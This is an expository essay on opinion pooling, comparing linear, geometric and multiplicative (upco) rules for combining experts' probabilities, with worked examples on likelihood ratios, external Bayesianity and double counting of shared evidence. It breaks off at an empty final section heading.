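# Geometric Pooling and Multiplying Other People's Likelihood Ratios: Combining Expert Probabilities Without Double Counting

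## Odds, likelihood ratios and the problem of combining forecasts

Opinion pooling combines several people's probabilities for the same event into a single probability. Researchers have studied ways of doing it since at least the 1960s. Elkin and Pettigrew's *Opinion Pooling* (2024) describes three epidemiologists who are 20%, 60% and 70% sure that polio will be gone by 2030. A policymaker who has to plan spending on polio care wants one figure.

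A pooling rule is a function that turns the individual probabilities into one set of probabilities. Linear pooling averages the probabilities, geometric pooling averages their logarithms, and multiplicative pooling multiplies the probabilities. The choice hardly matters for the epidemiologists, since the results range from 47% to 50%. It matters a good deal when two experts both say 70%, because linear and geometric pooling return 70% while multiplicative pooling can return 84%.

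### Credences and odds

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a probability. An expert who says "70%" is reporting a credence of 0.7. Credences are assigned to the outcomes in a partition, a list of outcomes exactly one of which is true. The smallest useful partition has two outcomes (the event happens, or it does not), but a weather forecaster might use three: heavy rain, light rain and no rain. A coherent person's credences across a partition add up to 1.

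The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, or p/(1−p). A probability of 1/2 gives odds of 1, 2/3 gives odds of 2, and 9/10 gives odds of 9. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), a racehorse whose odds of winning are 7 to 5 has a 7/12 chance of winning.

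Log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are zero at 50% and symmetric around it, so 70% corresponds to +0.85 and 30% to −0.85. The same change in probability produces a larger change in log odds near 0% or 100%. Moving from 50% to 90% adds 2.20, and moving from 90% to 99% adds another 2.40.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the number of times more probable that evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is at its simplest in terms of odds:

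odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The statistician I. J. Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, uses a die that is either fair or loaded, where the loaded die shows a six one third of the time. A six is twice as probable from the loaded die (1/3 against 1/6), so its likelihood ratio is 2. Any other face has a likelihood ratio of 4/5 (2/3 against 5/6). Suppose a gambler is 10% confident that the die is loaded, which is odds of 1/9, and then sees a six, another six and a four. The new odds are 1/9 × 2 × 2 × 4/5, or about 0.36, so the gambler should now be 26% confident that the die is loaded. Multiplying the ratios is valid because the rolls are independent once we know whether the die is loaded.

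Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The gambler's log-odds start at −2.20, the two sixes add 1.39, the four subtracts 0.22, and the total is −1.03. Good calls the logarithm of the likelihood ratio the "weight of evidence" and states the rule as "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence = final log-odds". Alan Turing used the same quantity for codebreaking in 1941 and measured it in decibans. Good thought one deciban was about the smallest weight of evidence that human judgment can perceive.

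A Bayes factor is the number by which evidence multiplies the odds. According to *J. B. S. Haldane’s Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (2015), it reduces to a likelihood ratio when the hypotheses are simple. The hypotheses in the die example are simple because each one fixes the exact probability of every roll.

### Why a reported probability is not a likelihood ratio

Good's line also works in reverse. Any credence, expressed in log odds, can be split into a starting point and the weight of the evidence the person has since acquired. For a group of experts, the natural starting point is the baseline, which is the probability they would all give on their common background information alone. Many authors call it the common prior.

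A single reported probability does not reveal how much comes from the prior odds and how much from the likelihood ratio. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a randomly chosen American who was alive on 1 January 2000. The probability that this person died during the year was 0.87%. Learning that the person was at least 75, which was about ten times more probable among those who died than among those who lived, raises the probability of death to 8.2%. Someone who heard only "8.2%" might think the speaker had evidence that the person survived, when the speaker had quite strong evidence that the person died but started from a very low baseline.

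When an expert says 70%, the odds of 7/3 are the expert's conclusion after seeing the evidence. They equal the likelihood ratio of that evidence only if the expert started from a baseline of 50%, where the odds are 1. From a baseline of 10%, an expert needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 21 to reach 70%. From a baseline of 90%, the same report means that the expert has found evidence against the event, with a likelihood ratio of about 1/4.

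### The three formulas

Suppose n people give credences over the same partition, and let P₁(A), …, Pₙ(A) be their credences in one outcome A. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) write the pooled probability of A as follows.

| Rule | Pooled probability of A | Two experts at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | w₁P₁(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A) | 70% |
| Geometric | c × P₁(A)^w₁ × … × Pₙ(A)^wₙ | 70% |
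| Multiplicative | c × P₀(A) × P₁(A) × … × Pₙ(A) | 84%, if P₀ is the same for every outcome |

The weights w₁ to wₙ are fixed and nonnegative, and they sum to 1. If they are equal, each is 1/n. The constant c rescales the results so that they sum to 1 across the partition. Linear pooling doesn't need c, because a weighted average of probabilities that sum to 1 also sums to 1.

P₀ is a fixed correcting factor that may differ between outcomes. If it is the same for every outcome, it cancels in the rescaling, leaving plain multiplication of credences. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) named this version upco in *Updating on the Credences of Others*. Elkin and Pettigrew use "multiplicative" more broadly, for a family in which the exponents may sum to any positive number, which includes geometric pooling.

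On a yes-or-no question, geometric pooling with equal weights averages everyone's log odds, while Upco adds them.

The three epidemiologists' credences in eradication are 20%, 60% and 70%, so their linear pool is 50%. The geometric mean of these credences is 0.438, and that of their credences against eradication is 0.458. These sum to less than 1, and rescaling them gives a geometric pool of 48.9%. Upco multiplies the odds of 1/4, 3/2 and 7/3 to get 0.875, which is a probability of 46.7%. The geometric pool and upco give similar results here because one expert leans strongly against eradication and two lean moderately for it. Their log odds nearly cancel, so dividing the sum by three makes little difference.

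When two experts both give an event a probability of 70%, the arithmetic mean is also 70%. The geometric means are 0.7 for the event and 0.3 against it, which already sum to 1, so geometric pooling also gives 70%. Upco multiplies the experts' odds, 7/3 by 7/3, to get 49/9, or about 5.4, which is a probability of 84%.

### Should the group say 70%, or more?

Dietrich (2008) opens *Bayesian Group Belief* by asking what probability a group should give a hypothesis when every member gives it 70%. Should the group also say 70%, or something higher because several people have independently confirmed the hypothesis? Dietrich answers that the members' probabilities alone don't settle this, because it also depends on what each person knows and what prior probability each started with.

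If two experts have read exactly the same file, have no other information, and both say 70%, the second forecast adds no new facts, and Dietrich sees good reason for the group to adopt 70%. But if both began at 50% and each found a separate piece of evidence strong enough to move one person to 70%, somebody who had both pieces would be more confident than either expert.

If the two experts' evidence is conditionally independent, Bayes' rule gives the combined odds as the baseline odds multiplied by each expert's likelihood ratio. Conditional independence means that, once we know whether the event happens, knowing one expert's evidence would not help predict the other's.

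| Baseline | Likelihood ratio behind each report of 70% | Probability on both experts' evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21 | 98% |
| 50% | 2.3 | 84% |
| 70% | 1 | 70% |
| 90% | 0.26 | 38% |

The same pair of reports can therefore support anything from near certainty to a probability well under one half. In the last row, both experts have evidence against the event, and the combined evidence lowers the probability more than either expert's evidence does alone. Upco's answer of 84% is correct in the second row, where the baseline is 50%.

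### Shared and private information

Dietrich calls information shared only if every member of the group has it, and private if only one member does. Dietrich and List build their treatment on two opposite cases. In the first, all the experts have the same information, perhaps because they have told each other everything, and any remaining disagreement comes from interpreting it differently. In the second, each expert has private evidence in addition to the background they all share. If every member of a climate panel in the second case starts from a much lower probability and arrives at 90%, their combined evidence supports a probability above 90%.

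Real groups mostly fall in between. Some evidence is subgroup information, known to more than one expert but not to all. Private evidence can also be correlated, and the joint strength of two correlated findings is not the product of their likelihood ratios. Either situation can cause double counting, where one piece of evidence moves the pooled probability more than once because several experts used it. If the two experts at 70% both started at 50% and moved because of the same leaked memo, an answer of 84% counts the memo twice. Overlap can be corrected for, but only with some knowledge of which evidence each expert used.

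It is not always clear what "the same information" means. Easwaran and colleagues give the example of chicken-sexers, who in philosophical lore can tell male chicks from female ones without being able to explain how. Two of them look at the same chick, and one is 70% confident that it is male while the other is 90% confident. They may have responded to different cues, but neither can say which.

The economist John Harsanyi held that rational people's beliefs differ only because their information does. If he was right, we would find a common baseline by tracing everyone's experience back far enough. Dietrich thinks rational people can have the same information and still hold different beliefs, in which case the group has no single baseline until somebody chooses one.

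### What the single number is for

Sometimes the combined probability has to represent the opinion of a group. In one of Elkin and Pettigrew's examples, a court deciding whether a company's board is liable for an injury may need to know how probable the board as a body thought the injury was. That question can have an answer even if no director changes their mind. As Easwaran and colleagues point out, writers on this problem often assume that the members have already explained their reasons to each other and that nobody wishes to revise any further. Fairness can be a legitimate aim when representing a group's opinion. Dietrich and List note that a procedural standard might give every member equal weight, while a standard of accuracy would favour the more competent.

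Revising one's own opinion after hearing someone else's is a different task. A Bayesian treats the other person's report as evidence like any other. The listener estimates how many times more likely this person would be to say "70%" if the event were going to happen than if it were not, and multiplies their own odds by that ratio. If a colleague says 70% about everything, the ratio is 1 and the listener's odds should not change. Easwaran and colleagues accept this as the correct method for anyone who can carry it out, but it requires opinions about what every peer one might meet would say in every circumstance. Few people have such opinions, which is why there is interest in simpler methods.

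The remaining task is to extract the evidence behind the opinions and believe what one would after seeing all of it. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024) give an example in *Updating on the evidence of others*. Two friends have a coin of unknown bias and start by treating every possible bias as equally probable. Each flips it 20 times privately. One gets 5 heads and the other gets 15, and each draws a curve showing how probable each bias now is. Together they have seen 20 heads in 40 flips, which supports a curve with a single peak at an even coin. The linear average of their two curves instead has two peaks, one for a coin that favours tails and one for a coin that favours heads. That average fairly represents what the friends currently think, but it is a bad summary of the 40 flips, since either of those coins would be unlikely to give 20 heads in 40. Multiplying the curves gives the 40-flip answer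 in this case because the friends started from a uniform distribution and the flips are independent given the coin's bias.

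## Averaging log odds, and why the order of updating should not matter

When a group that has settled on a probability receives new evidence, it can update that probability directly, or its members can update their own probabilities and pool them again. The main argument for geometric pooling is that both methods give the same answer. The statistician Albert Madansky studied this requirement in 1964 and called the rules that meet it externally Bayesian.

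External Bayesianity concerns public evidence. Every member sees it and agrees on how probable it was under each outcome, but they may disagree by any amount about how probable the outcomes are.

### The same evidence, before and after pooling

Suppose one geologist gives a 10% chance of groundwater under a site, and another gives 50%. Both then read a survey whose result is nine times more probable if the water is there than if it isn't. The survey multiplies each geologist's odds by 9, so their probabilities rise to 50% and 90%.

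| Rule | Pool before the survey | Apply the survey to that pool | Let each geologist update, then pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | 25% | 75% | 75% |
| Linear | 30% | 79% | 70% |
| Upco | 10% | 50% | 90% |

Only geometric pooling gives the same answer in the last two columns. Under linear pooling, the group's figure rises from 30% to 70% if the geologists update first. That multiplies the odds by only 5.4, although everyone agrees that the survey should multiply them by 9. Upco overshoots because it counts the survey once for each geologist, which multiplies the group's odds by 81.

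Dietrich and List point out that a rule whose answer depends on the order of pooling and updating invites manipulation. If a committee averages probabilities, a chair who wants to drill can get 79% instead of 70% by collecting the opinions before releasing the survey. Even an honest chair who wanted the best estimate would have to decide which figure was better.

There is also a betting argument, which Dietrich's *A theory of Bayesian groups* credits to Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak. Before the survey, a committee that uses linear pooling should be willing to pay 79 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if there is water, with a refund if the survey result isn't good. After a good result, the committee values the same ticket at 70 cents. A bookmaker could sell the committee the ticket for 79 cents and buy it back for 70, gaining 9 cents if the result is good and losing nothing otherwise.

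### Why the weights have to sum to 1

To prove that geometric pooling passes the test, let G(A) be the product P₁(A)^w₁ × … × Pₙ(A)^wₙ, which is the geometric pool of outcome A before rescaling. Let L(A) be the probability of the new evidence if A is true.

A group that pools first and then applies Bayes' rule gives A a probability proportional to

G(A) × L(A)

If the members update first, each person's credence in A becomes proportional to Pᵢ(A) × L(A). Pooling these credences gives A a probability proportional to

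[P₁(A)L(A)]^w₁ × … × [Pₙ(A)L(A)]^wₙ = G(A) × L(A)^(w₁ + … + wₙ)

The two expressions agree for every possible piece of evidence only if the weights sum to 1. Each member's rescaling constant is the same for all outcomes, so it cancels in the final rescaling. The proof is shorter for a yes-or-no question, because public evidence adds the same amount to everyone's log odds and therefore to their average.

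The proof also explains the last row of the table. Upco gives each geologist a weight of 1, so the weights sum to 2 and the group squares the survey's likelihood ratio. If the weights summed to one half, the group would take the square root of that ratio and multiply its odds by 3.

Some evidence only rules out outcomes. A forecaster with credences in sun, cloud and rain might learn for certain that it won't rain. L(A) is then 1 for the remaining outcomes and 0 for the others, and raising 1 or 0 to a positive power changes nothing. Dietrich shows that, for evidence of this kind, weighted geometric rules give the same result whether people update before or after pooling. This holds whatever the weights sum to, as long as at least one person has a positive weight. It also holds for Upco. The restriction on the sum comes from evidence that can't be expressed as a set of the outcomes, such as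 a radio forecast of rain, which makes some outcomes more probable without excluding any.

Evidence can also shift people's probabilities without making anything certain, as when someone glimpses a card in poor light. Philosophers call updating on such evidence Jeffrey conditioning. Wagner (2010) showed that, for discrete distributions, the externally Bayesian rules are exactly those that give the same result whether this updating comes before or after pooling, provided the evidence is described by the ratios of new to old odds. The equivalence fails if the evidence is described by people's new probabilities instead. Two people who take the same glimpse equally seriously multiply their odds by the same number, but they end up with the same probability only if they started with the same one.

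### Which other rules pass

Passing a reasonable test counts more in a rule's favor if few other rules pass it. In *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, Genest (1984) considered people who hold different distributions for an unknown quantity but agree on the likelihood of the data, and showed that under certain regularity conditions the geometric pool with nonnegative weights summing to 1 is the only externally Bayesian formula. In *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986) described every externally Bayesian formula and gave conditions under which the group's opinion must be proportional to a geometric average.

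Without such extra conditions, the class is wider. Dietrich and List explain that the weights may vary with the opinions, as long as updating on public evidence doesn't change them. For example, a rule could give an expert less weight the further their log odds are from everyone else's. This rule is still allowed because public evidence shifts everyone's log odds by the same amount, which leaves the distances between them unchanged.

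On yes-or-no questions, even the median is externally Bayesian. The median of the three epidemiologists' forecasts of 20%, 60% and 70% is 60%, and no public evidence can change which forecast is in the middle. Their geometric pool is 49%. External Bayesianity gives no reason to prefer either figure.

In 2019 Dietrich proved that with at least three outcomes, the only rules that handle all public evidence correctly are geometric ones with fixed weights summing to 1. The theorem requires that the group consider all the outcomes equally probable whenever every member does, and that small changes in opinion not make the pooled probabilities jump. It also assumes that there is always at least one outcome that nobody has ruled out.

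The example of sun, cloud and rain shows why the third outcome matters. If everyone learns that it won't rain, each person's opinion reduces to their odds of sun against cloud. The group's odds of sun against cloud must therefore depend only on those odds, and the same goes for every other pair. But the odds of sun against rain always equal the odds of sun against cloud multiplied by the odds of cloud against rain. The group's odds must satisfy this relation whatever the members think, and the only continuous rules that ensure this multiply fixed powers of the members' odds.

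With three or more outcomes, the median odds for different pairs can be inconsistent. Suppose three forecasters give sun against cloud odds of 1, 1 and 8, and cloud against rain odds of 1, 8 and 1. Both medians are 1, which implies that sun and rain are equally probable. But the forecasters' odds of sun against rain are 1, 8 and 8, with a median of 8. This conflict cannot arise for a yes-or-no question, which has only one pair of outcomes.

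Before this theorem, Dietrich and List concluded that geometric pooling still lacked a fully compelling axiomatic case. External Bayesianity and the preservation of unanimous opinions do not rule out the wider class, and Dietrich and List found the axioms that single out fixed weights technical and arguably not compelling in themselves. Dietrich's two extra conditions are easier to accept, but the proof relies on evidence that eliminates outcomes completely. The older statistical work excluded probabilities and likelihoods of zero, and Dietrich notes that rules with varying weights remain possible in that framework, so a panel whose members never rule out any outcome can still use them.

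Dietrich and List also limit external Bayesianity to shared information. Suppose each geologist had commissioned a separate survey, and the two independent surveys had each favoured water by a factor of 9. Together, the surveys would favour water by a factor of 81, but geometric pooling would still multiply the odds by only 9. For private evidence, Dietrich and List replace external Bayesianity with individualwise Bayesianity, which geometric pooling does not satisfy.

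### Should a good prediction earn more weight?

New evidence bears on the experts as well as on the question, since some of them will have expected it more than others. It seems natural to give more weight afterwards to those who assigned it a higher probability, but fixed weights don't allow this.

Suppose the survey gives a positive result at 90% of sites with water and 10% of sites without. The geologist who started at 10% gave a positive result an 18% chance, and the one who started at 50% gave it a 50% chance. Someone who believed that exactly one of them had the right model, but had no idea which, should now give the second geologist 74% of the weight. With these new weights, the arithmetic mean of their updated credences is 79%, the same as if the group had pooled linearly before updating. Linear pooling handles the survey correctly if the weights are updated by how well each geologist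 predicted the result. Applying the same weights to the geometric pool gives 83% instead of the 75% the group would get by pooling first, which breaks external Bayesianity.

The calculation is correct, but it is a weaker objection to geometric pooling than it looks. The two geologists agree about how reliable the survey is. The second expected a positive result more strongly only because they already thought water more likely. With fixed weights, linear pooling multiplies the pooled odds by only 5.4, and changing the weights restores the full factor of 9. Geometric pooling already multiplies the odds by 9 with fixed weights, so changing the weights as well raises the factor to about 15.

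The objection still applies when the evidence reveals something about the experts that their credences on this question do not capture. If one geologist generally understands the terrain better, a surprising survey may be a sign of it, and fixed weights ignore that information. One practical answer is to keep the weights fixed within a question and revise them between questions. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, studied an aggregator who does this. A scoring rule rewards each forecast according to what happens, and after every question the aggregator shifts the weights in the direction that would have improved the score. If the scores are bounded, the aggregator's total shortfall against the best fixed weights in hindsight grows no faster than the square root of the number of questions, so the average shortfall per question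 shrinks towards zero. The logarithmic score, which pairs naturally with geometric pooling, has no lower bound, and Neyman (2024) treats the geometric case separately in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*.

This answer works for forecasters with a record on many similar questions, but it helps less with a single question that stays open for decades, where the interim evidence may be the only way to test the experts.

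### An average of the experts' evidence

Geometric pooling can also be understood through what it does to evidence. Each expert's log odds are the baseline log odds plus the weight of that expert's evidence. If all the experts started from the same baseline, their average log odds are

baseline log odds + average weight of the experts' evidence

Neyman describes the result as the opinion of a hypothetical expert whose evidence is as strong as the average of everyone's evidence. Neyman and Roughgarden interpret it the same way.

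Neyman's example has a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert checks under the first bed, sees nothing, and gives the three beds 0.04%, 49.98% and 49.98%. Another checks under the second bed, sees nothing, and gives 49.98%, 0.04% and 49.98%. The linear pool leaves the third bed at 49.98%, the same as each expert gave it after checking one bed. The geometric pool raises it to 94.6%. If the monster was equally likely to be under any bed and the two checks were independent, the correct figure on both experts' evidence is 99.8%. The geometric pool comes close to that figure because each expert's very low probability reflects very strong evidence, which is still strong when its weight is halved.

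Averaging log odds is exactly right if the experts share all their evidence. In another of Neyman's examples, a coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at the start. Two experts see the same flip land heads, and each puts the chance of heads on the next flip at 2/3. Because they saw the same flip, 2/3 is also the right pooled answer. If they had seen two different flips, both heads, the right answer would be 3/4, but averaging would still give 2/3.

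A second reading treats the pool as a compromise that lies as close as possible to everyone's opinion. The usual measure of distance here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For distributions q and p it is the sum, over all outcomes, of q(A) × ln[q(A)/p(A)]. If q were the right distribution, this is how much a forecaster who reported p would expect to lose under the logarithmic score, which pays the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. The geometric pool is the q with the smallest weighted average divergence to the experts' distributions. To see this, combine the experts' terms:

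w₁D(q, P₁) + … + wₙD(q, Pₙ) = D(q, geometric pool) + ln c

D is the divergence and c is the rescaling constant in the geometric formula. The last term does not depend on q, and the divergence is zero only if q is the geometric pool itself. Neyman and Roughgarden generalise a 2009 result by Abbas to a family of such divergences, each corresponding to a different scoring rule.

The same paper interprets the constant ln c as a guaranteed gain. Suppose a client pays you by the logarithmic score, and you pay each of your experts by the same score in proportion to their weights. If you report the geometric pool, you earn ln c whatever happens, and no other report guarantees as much. For the two geologists before the survey, the gain is 0.11 whether or not there is water.

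This result supports geometric pooling only for someone who already has a reason to use the logarithmic score. Neyman and Roughgarden show that the quadratic score, which measures squared distance, leads to linear pooling in the same way. Reversing the divergence, so that it runs from each expert to the pool, also gives the linear pool. Forecasts of 1% and 0.1% are very different under the logarithmic score but nearly the same under the quadratic score. The choice between the two pools depends partly on how much the difference between such forecasts matters.

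### When the pool recovers all the evidence

Baccelli and Stewart (2020), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, found a setting in which geometric pooling recovers everything the group knows, even though an average of the evidence should fall short when people know different things. Everyone starts from the same prior, which gives positive probability to every possible state of the world. Each person privately and correctly learns that the truth lies within some set of states, then updates and announces their whole new distribution.

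Pettigrew and Weisberg illustrate this in *Geometric Pooling* with a coin tossed twice. One person sees the first toss land heads, and the other sees the second land tails. Together they know the sequence was heads then tails (HT).

| | HH | HT | TH | TT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared prior | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| After seeing the first toss | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| After seeing the second toss | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
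| Linear pool | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Geometric pool | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The general proof holds for any positive weights that sum to 1. If anyone has ruled out a state, that person gives it probability zero, so its geometric mean is zero. For every remaining state, each person's new probability is the prior multiplied by a constant, and so is the weighted geometric average. Rescaling this average gives the prior updated on everybody's evidence. Under the same assumptions, Baccelli and Stewart prove that linear pooling with positive weights gives this result only if everyone learned the same thing.

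The coin example also shows synergy, meaning that the pooled probability is more extreme than any individual's. Both people give HT a probability of 1/3, but the pooled probability is 1. Baccelli and Stewart show that in their setting geometric pooling produces synergy exactly when the group as a whole knows more than any single member. The synergy in the coin example depends on pooling the full distributions. If the two people had reported only their probability of HT against everything else, the pooled probability would have been 1/3.

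The result depends heavily on probabilities of zero. Statisticians have often criticized geometric pooling because one person's zero eliminates an outcome for the whole group. Baccelli and Stewart turn this into an advantage by assuming that nobody ever rules out the truth. A panel cannot rely on that assumption if a member might rule out the truth by mistake.

Pettigrew and Weisberg accept the theorem but think it gives geometric pooling only limited support, because other rules also recover the combined evidence. One is harmonic pooling, which for two people divides the product of their probabilities by the sum, then rescales the results to add to 1.

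If the two people started from different priors, geometric pooling gives the geometric pool of those priors, updated on all the evidence. This suits someone who respects the other person's prior. Someone who wants only the other person's evidence would do better to keep their own credences, remove the states the other person has ruled out, and rescale.

Their most practical objection is that the method requires too much information. To use it, you need the other person's probability for every possible sequence of tosses. Anyone who has that list can usually tell what the other person saw from which sequences have probability zero, but it would be easier to ask them.

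### Half the weight of the coin flips

People can more easily share their opinions about the coin's bias, which is its chance of landing heads. Pettigrew and Weisberg consider two people who start by treating every bias as equally probable. One sees 70 heads in 100 flips, and the other sees 30 heads in a separate 100. After updating, the first person's probability for a bias b is proportional to b⁷⁰(1−b)³⁰, and the second person's is proportional to b³⁰(1−b)⁷⁰. The geometric pool is proportional to the square root of the product:

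√[b⁷⁰(1−b)³⁰ × b³⁰(1−b)⁷⁰] = b⁵⁰(1−b)⁵⁰

This is what one person would believe after seeing 50 heads in 100 flips. Together, the two people have seen 100 heads in 200 flips, so the curve should be proportional to b¹⁰⁰(1−b)¹⁰⁰. Geometric pooling correctly puts the peak at an even coin, but its curve is too wide, with a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points when the full evidence supports 3.5. The linear pool does much worse, with two separate peaks as in the earlier coin example.

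Pettigrew and Weisberg prove in general that if one person sees k heads in m flips and another sees l heads in n different flips, the geometric pool is what one would believe after seeing (k + l)/2 heads in (m + n)/2 flips. This holds for any shared prior, and for dice as well as coins. If the priors differ, their geometric pool replaces the shared prior. More evidence is lost in larger groups. With 50 people, each sample counts for a fiftieth of its real size.

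People can have unequal influence on the pool even when their weights are equal. Suppose one person sees 8 heads in 10 flips and the other sees 300 heads in 1,000. The geometric pool of their curves matches 154 heads in 505 flips, so it puts the chance of heads on the next flip at about 31%, very close to what all the data support. The larger sample dominates because it produces a much narrower curve. If the two people reported only their probability of heads on the next flip, 75% and 30%, the geometric pool would be 53%, because those two figures don't include the sample sizes.

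Raising each curve to the power of 1 instead of 1/2 would recover the full sample. Pettigrew and Weisberg explain why one might still prefer 1/2. Suppose two people each flip the coin once, pool their opinions, flip once more and pool again. One sees heads then tails, and the other sees tails twice, for a total of one head in four flips. With a power of 1, each person's opinion already includes both of the first flips after the first pooling, so they count those flips twice when they pool again. They end up with the beliefs they would have after two heads in six flips, a frequency of 1/3 instead of 1/4. With a power of 1/2, the frequency stays at 1/4 however often they pool, but they are only as confident as if they had seen two flips.

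## Multiplying odds as if each expert had independent evidence

When two people have seen different evidence, averaging their log odds gives each person's evidence half its weight. On a yes-or-no question, upco gives all the evidence full weight by multiplying their odds.

Easwaran and colleagues trace the two-person version of the formula to an 1857 article by George Boole on the testimony of witnesses. The formula is also a special case of multiplicative rules that Morris defended in the 1970s and Bordley in 1982. Morris and Bordley wanted to represent the opinion of a group, whereas Easwaran and colleagues wanted a shortcut for someone who hears another person's credence and cannot carry out the full Bayesian calculation. With only two yes-or-no questions and two other people who round their credences to the nearest tenth, that calculation already involves more than 300,000 combinations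 of facts and opinions.

They use "peer" for anyone who has responsibly formed an opinion from evidence and reasoning that probably differ from yours. Many philosophers use the word for someone who has the same evidence as you, and upco is much less suitable in that case.

### Turning a report into a likelihood ratio

When a peer tells you that their credence in an event A is q, you multiply your odds by the likelihood ratio of that report. To find the ratio, you need the chance of hearing q if A is true and the chance of hearing it if A is false.

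Easwaran and colleagues begin with a simple model of a reliable peer. The chance that the peer reports a probability of q for A is proportional to q if A is true and to 1−q if A is false. If the peer rounds to the nearest tenth, there are eleven possible reports, from 0 to 1. When A is true, a report of 0.1 has a 1/55 chance, 0.2 has a 2/55 chance, and so on up to 10/55 for 1. When A is false, the order is reversed, from 10/55 for a report of 0 down to 0 for a report of 1.

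A report of 0.8 then has probability 8/55 if A is true and 2/55 if A is false. The likelihood ratio is 4, which is also the odds for a credence of 0.8. In general, a report of q has a likelihood ratio of q/(1−q), so you update on the peer's credence by multiplying your odds by the peer's odds.

Few real people behave like this peer, whose most common report is complete certainty whenever A is true. Fortunately, a much wider family of likelihoods leads to the same rule. For unrounded reports, it is enough that the probability densities have the form

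if A is true: c × q × h(q)

if A is false: c × (1−q) × h(q)

Here c is a constant and h is any positive function for which both densities integrate to 1. The function h describes the peer's general habits, and it cancels when we divide one density by the other. For a very cautious peer, for example, h has a sharp peak at 50%. Upco still works for this peer as long as the occasional departures from 50% favour the truth in the right proportion.

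If you start at 50%, your odds are 1, so multiplying them by the peer's odds means adopting the peer's credence. Upco is therefore correct for exactly those peers whose credence you would adopt if you started at 50%. You could check whether a peer qualifies by looking at a long record of their forecasts. Among questions where the answer turned out to be yes half the time, their forecasts of 80% should have come true 80% of the time.

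For people who are reliably wrong, Easwaran and colleagues suggest swapping q and 1−q. If a film critic's taste is the opposite of yours and the critic is 80% sure you will enjoy a film, you divide your odds by 4 instead of multiplying them by 4.

With several peers, upco also requires their reports to be independent once we know whether A is true. The reports can still be correlated before we know, because one high report makes A more likely, which in turn makes another high report more likely. If the reports are correlated only because each peer is responding to the truth, the peers' likelihood ratios multiply, and your new odds are your old odds times every peer's odds.

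### When agreement should raise confidence

Upco can look very different from an average, even when only two people are involved.

| Your credence | Peer's credence | Arithmetic mean | Upco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 96% | 96.5% | 99.87% |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 69% |
| 40% | 90% | 65% | 86% |
| 30% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| 70% | 30% | 50% | 50% |

The first row is an example from the philosopher David Christensen. A doctor works out the dose of a drug and, allowing for a possible slip, is 97% confident in the answer. An equally qualified colleague, asked to work it out independently, arrives at the same dose with 96% confidence. Any average would make the first doctor slightly less confident. Christensen thinks the doctor should become more confident, and Easwaran and colleagues agree, because the dose is wrong only if both doctors made a mistake. If anything, the 99.87% from multiplying their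 odds is too low, because there are many wrong doses and two doctors who both slipped would rarely arrive at the same one.

Easwaran and colleagues use Bayes' rule to defend this kind of synergy, which may look like a defect because the pooled probability is higher than anybody's own. Suppose you and a friend watch a horse race. You are 80% confident that a certain horse won, and your friend says 80% too. If your friend is more likely to say this when the horse has won than when it has lost, the likelihood ratio is above 1 and your odds must go up, even though you were already at 80%.

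Linear and geometric pooling both leave you at 80%. Lehrer and Wagner regarded this as an obvious virtue because they thought a rule should preserve any probability everyone agrees on. Easwaran and colleagues object that such a rule never lets you treat a peer's agreement as evidence. In *Disagreement in a Group*, Eder also counts the lack of synergy as a challenge to averaging credences.

The argument shows that your credence should rise, but not how far. If your friend is only slightly more likely to say 80% when the horse has won than when it has lost, the right increase is tiny. Upco's increase from 80% to 94% is correct only if the likelihood ratio is 4.

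The table also shows that a rule can treat two people equally without putting them halfway between their opinions. Upco is symmetric, so both people in each row end up with the same credence, and swapping their opinions would not change it. But the person at 40% moves almost all the way to 90%, because 90% is much further from 50% in log odds than 40% is, and upco uses that distance to measure the strength of the evidence behind each opinion.

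Someone at 50% has no effect on the result. This makes sense if they have not looked into the question, because averaging would move you from 30% to 40% even though they have no evidence. It makes less sense if they started at 1% and found enough evidence to reach 50%. In that case, the formula needs to correct for their starting point.

In many familiar examples of disagreement, as in the last row, one person is as confident that something is true as the other is that it is false. Every rule that treats the two people alike, and the two answers alike, gives 50% here. Easwaran and colleagues think the popularity of such examples has misled philosophers into believing that respecting two opinions equally requires averaging them.

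### Consulting people in any order

Suppose your credence is 30% and two peers have credences of 50% and 80%. If you average your credence with each of theirs in turn, you end at 60% if you start with the 50% peer and 52.5% if you start with the 80% peer. Averaging all three at once gives 53.3%. Upco gives 63% in every case, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter.

An average can avoid the problem if you remember how many people have already influenced each of your opinions and adjust the weights accordingly. This is hard to keep track of, especially when one changed opinion affects others, as when a colleague's view on interest rates also alters your view on house prices. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Jeffrey Pooling*, consider a person who passes such changes on by Jeffrey conditioning. They show that upco is then the only standard rule for which the order of consulting peers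 doesn't matter. Linear, geometric and harmonic pooling share four minimal properties, and no alternative to upco with those properties makes the order irrelevant.

Upco also preserves some judgments that everyone shares. Suppose two people agree that two coin tosses are independent, but one thinks each coin has a 1/3 chance of heads and the other thinks 2/3. Multiplying their credences over the four possible results gives each result a probability of 1/4, so the tosses remain independent. Linear pooling gives 5/18 to two heads, 5/18 to two tails and 4/18 to each mixed result. Under those credences, seeing the first coin land heads raises the probability of heads on the second from 1/2 to 5/9, although both people agreed that the first toss had no bearing on the second. Geometric pooling also keeps the tosses independent, because both it and upco multiply powers of the credences.

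### Why only the margin of votes counts

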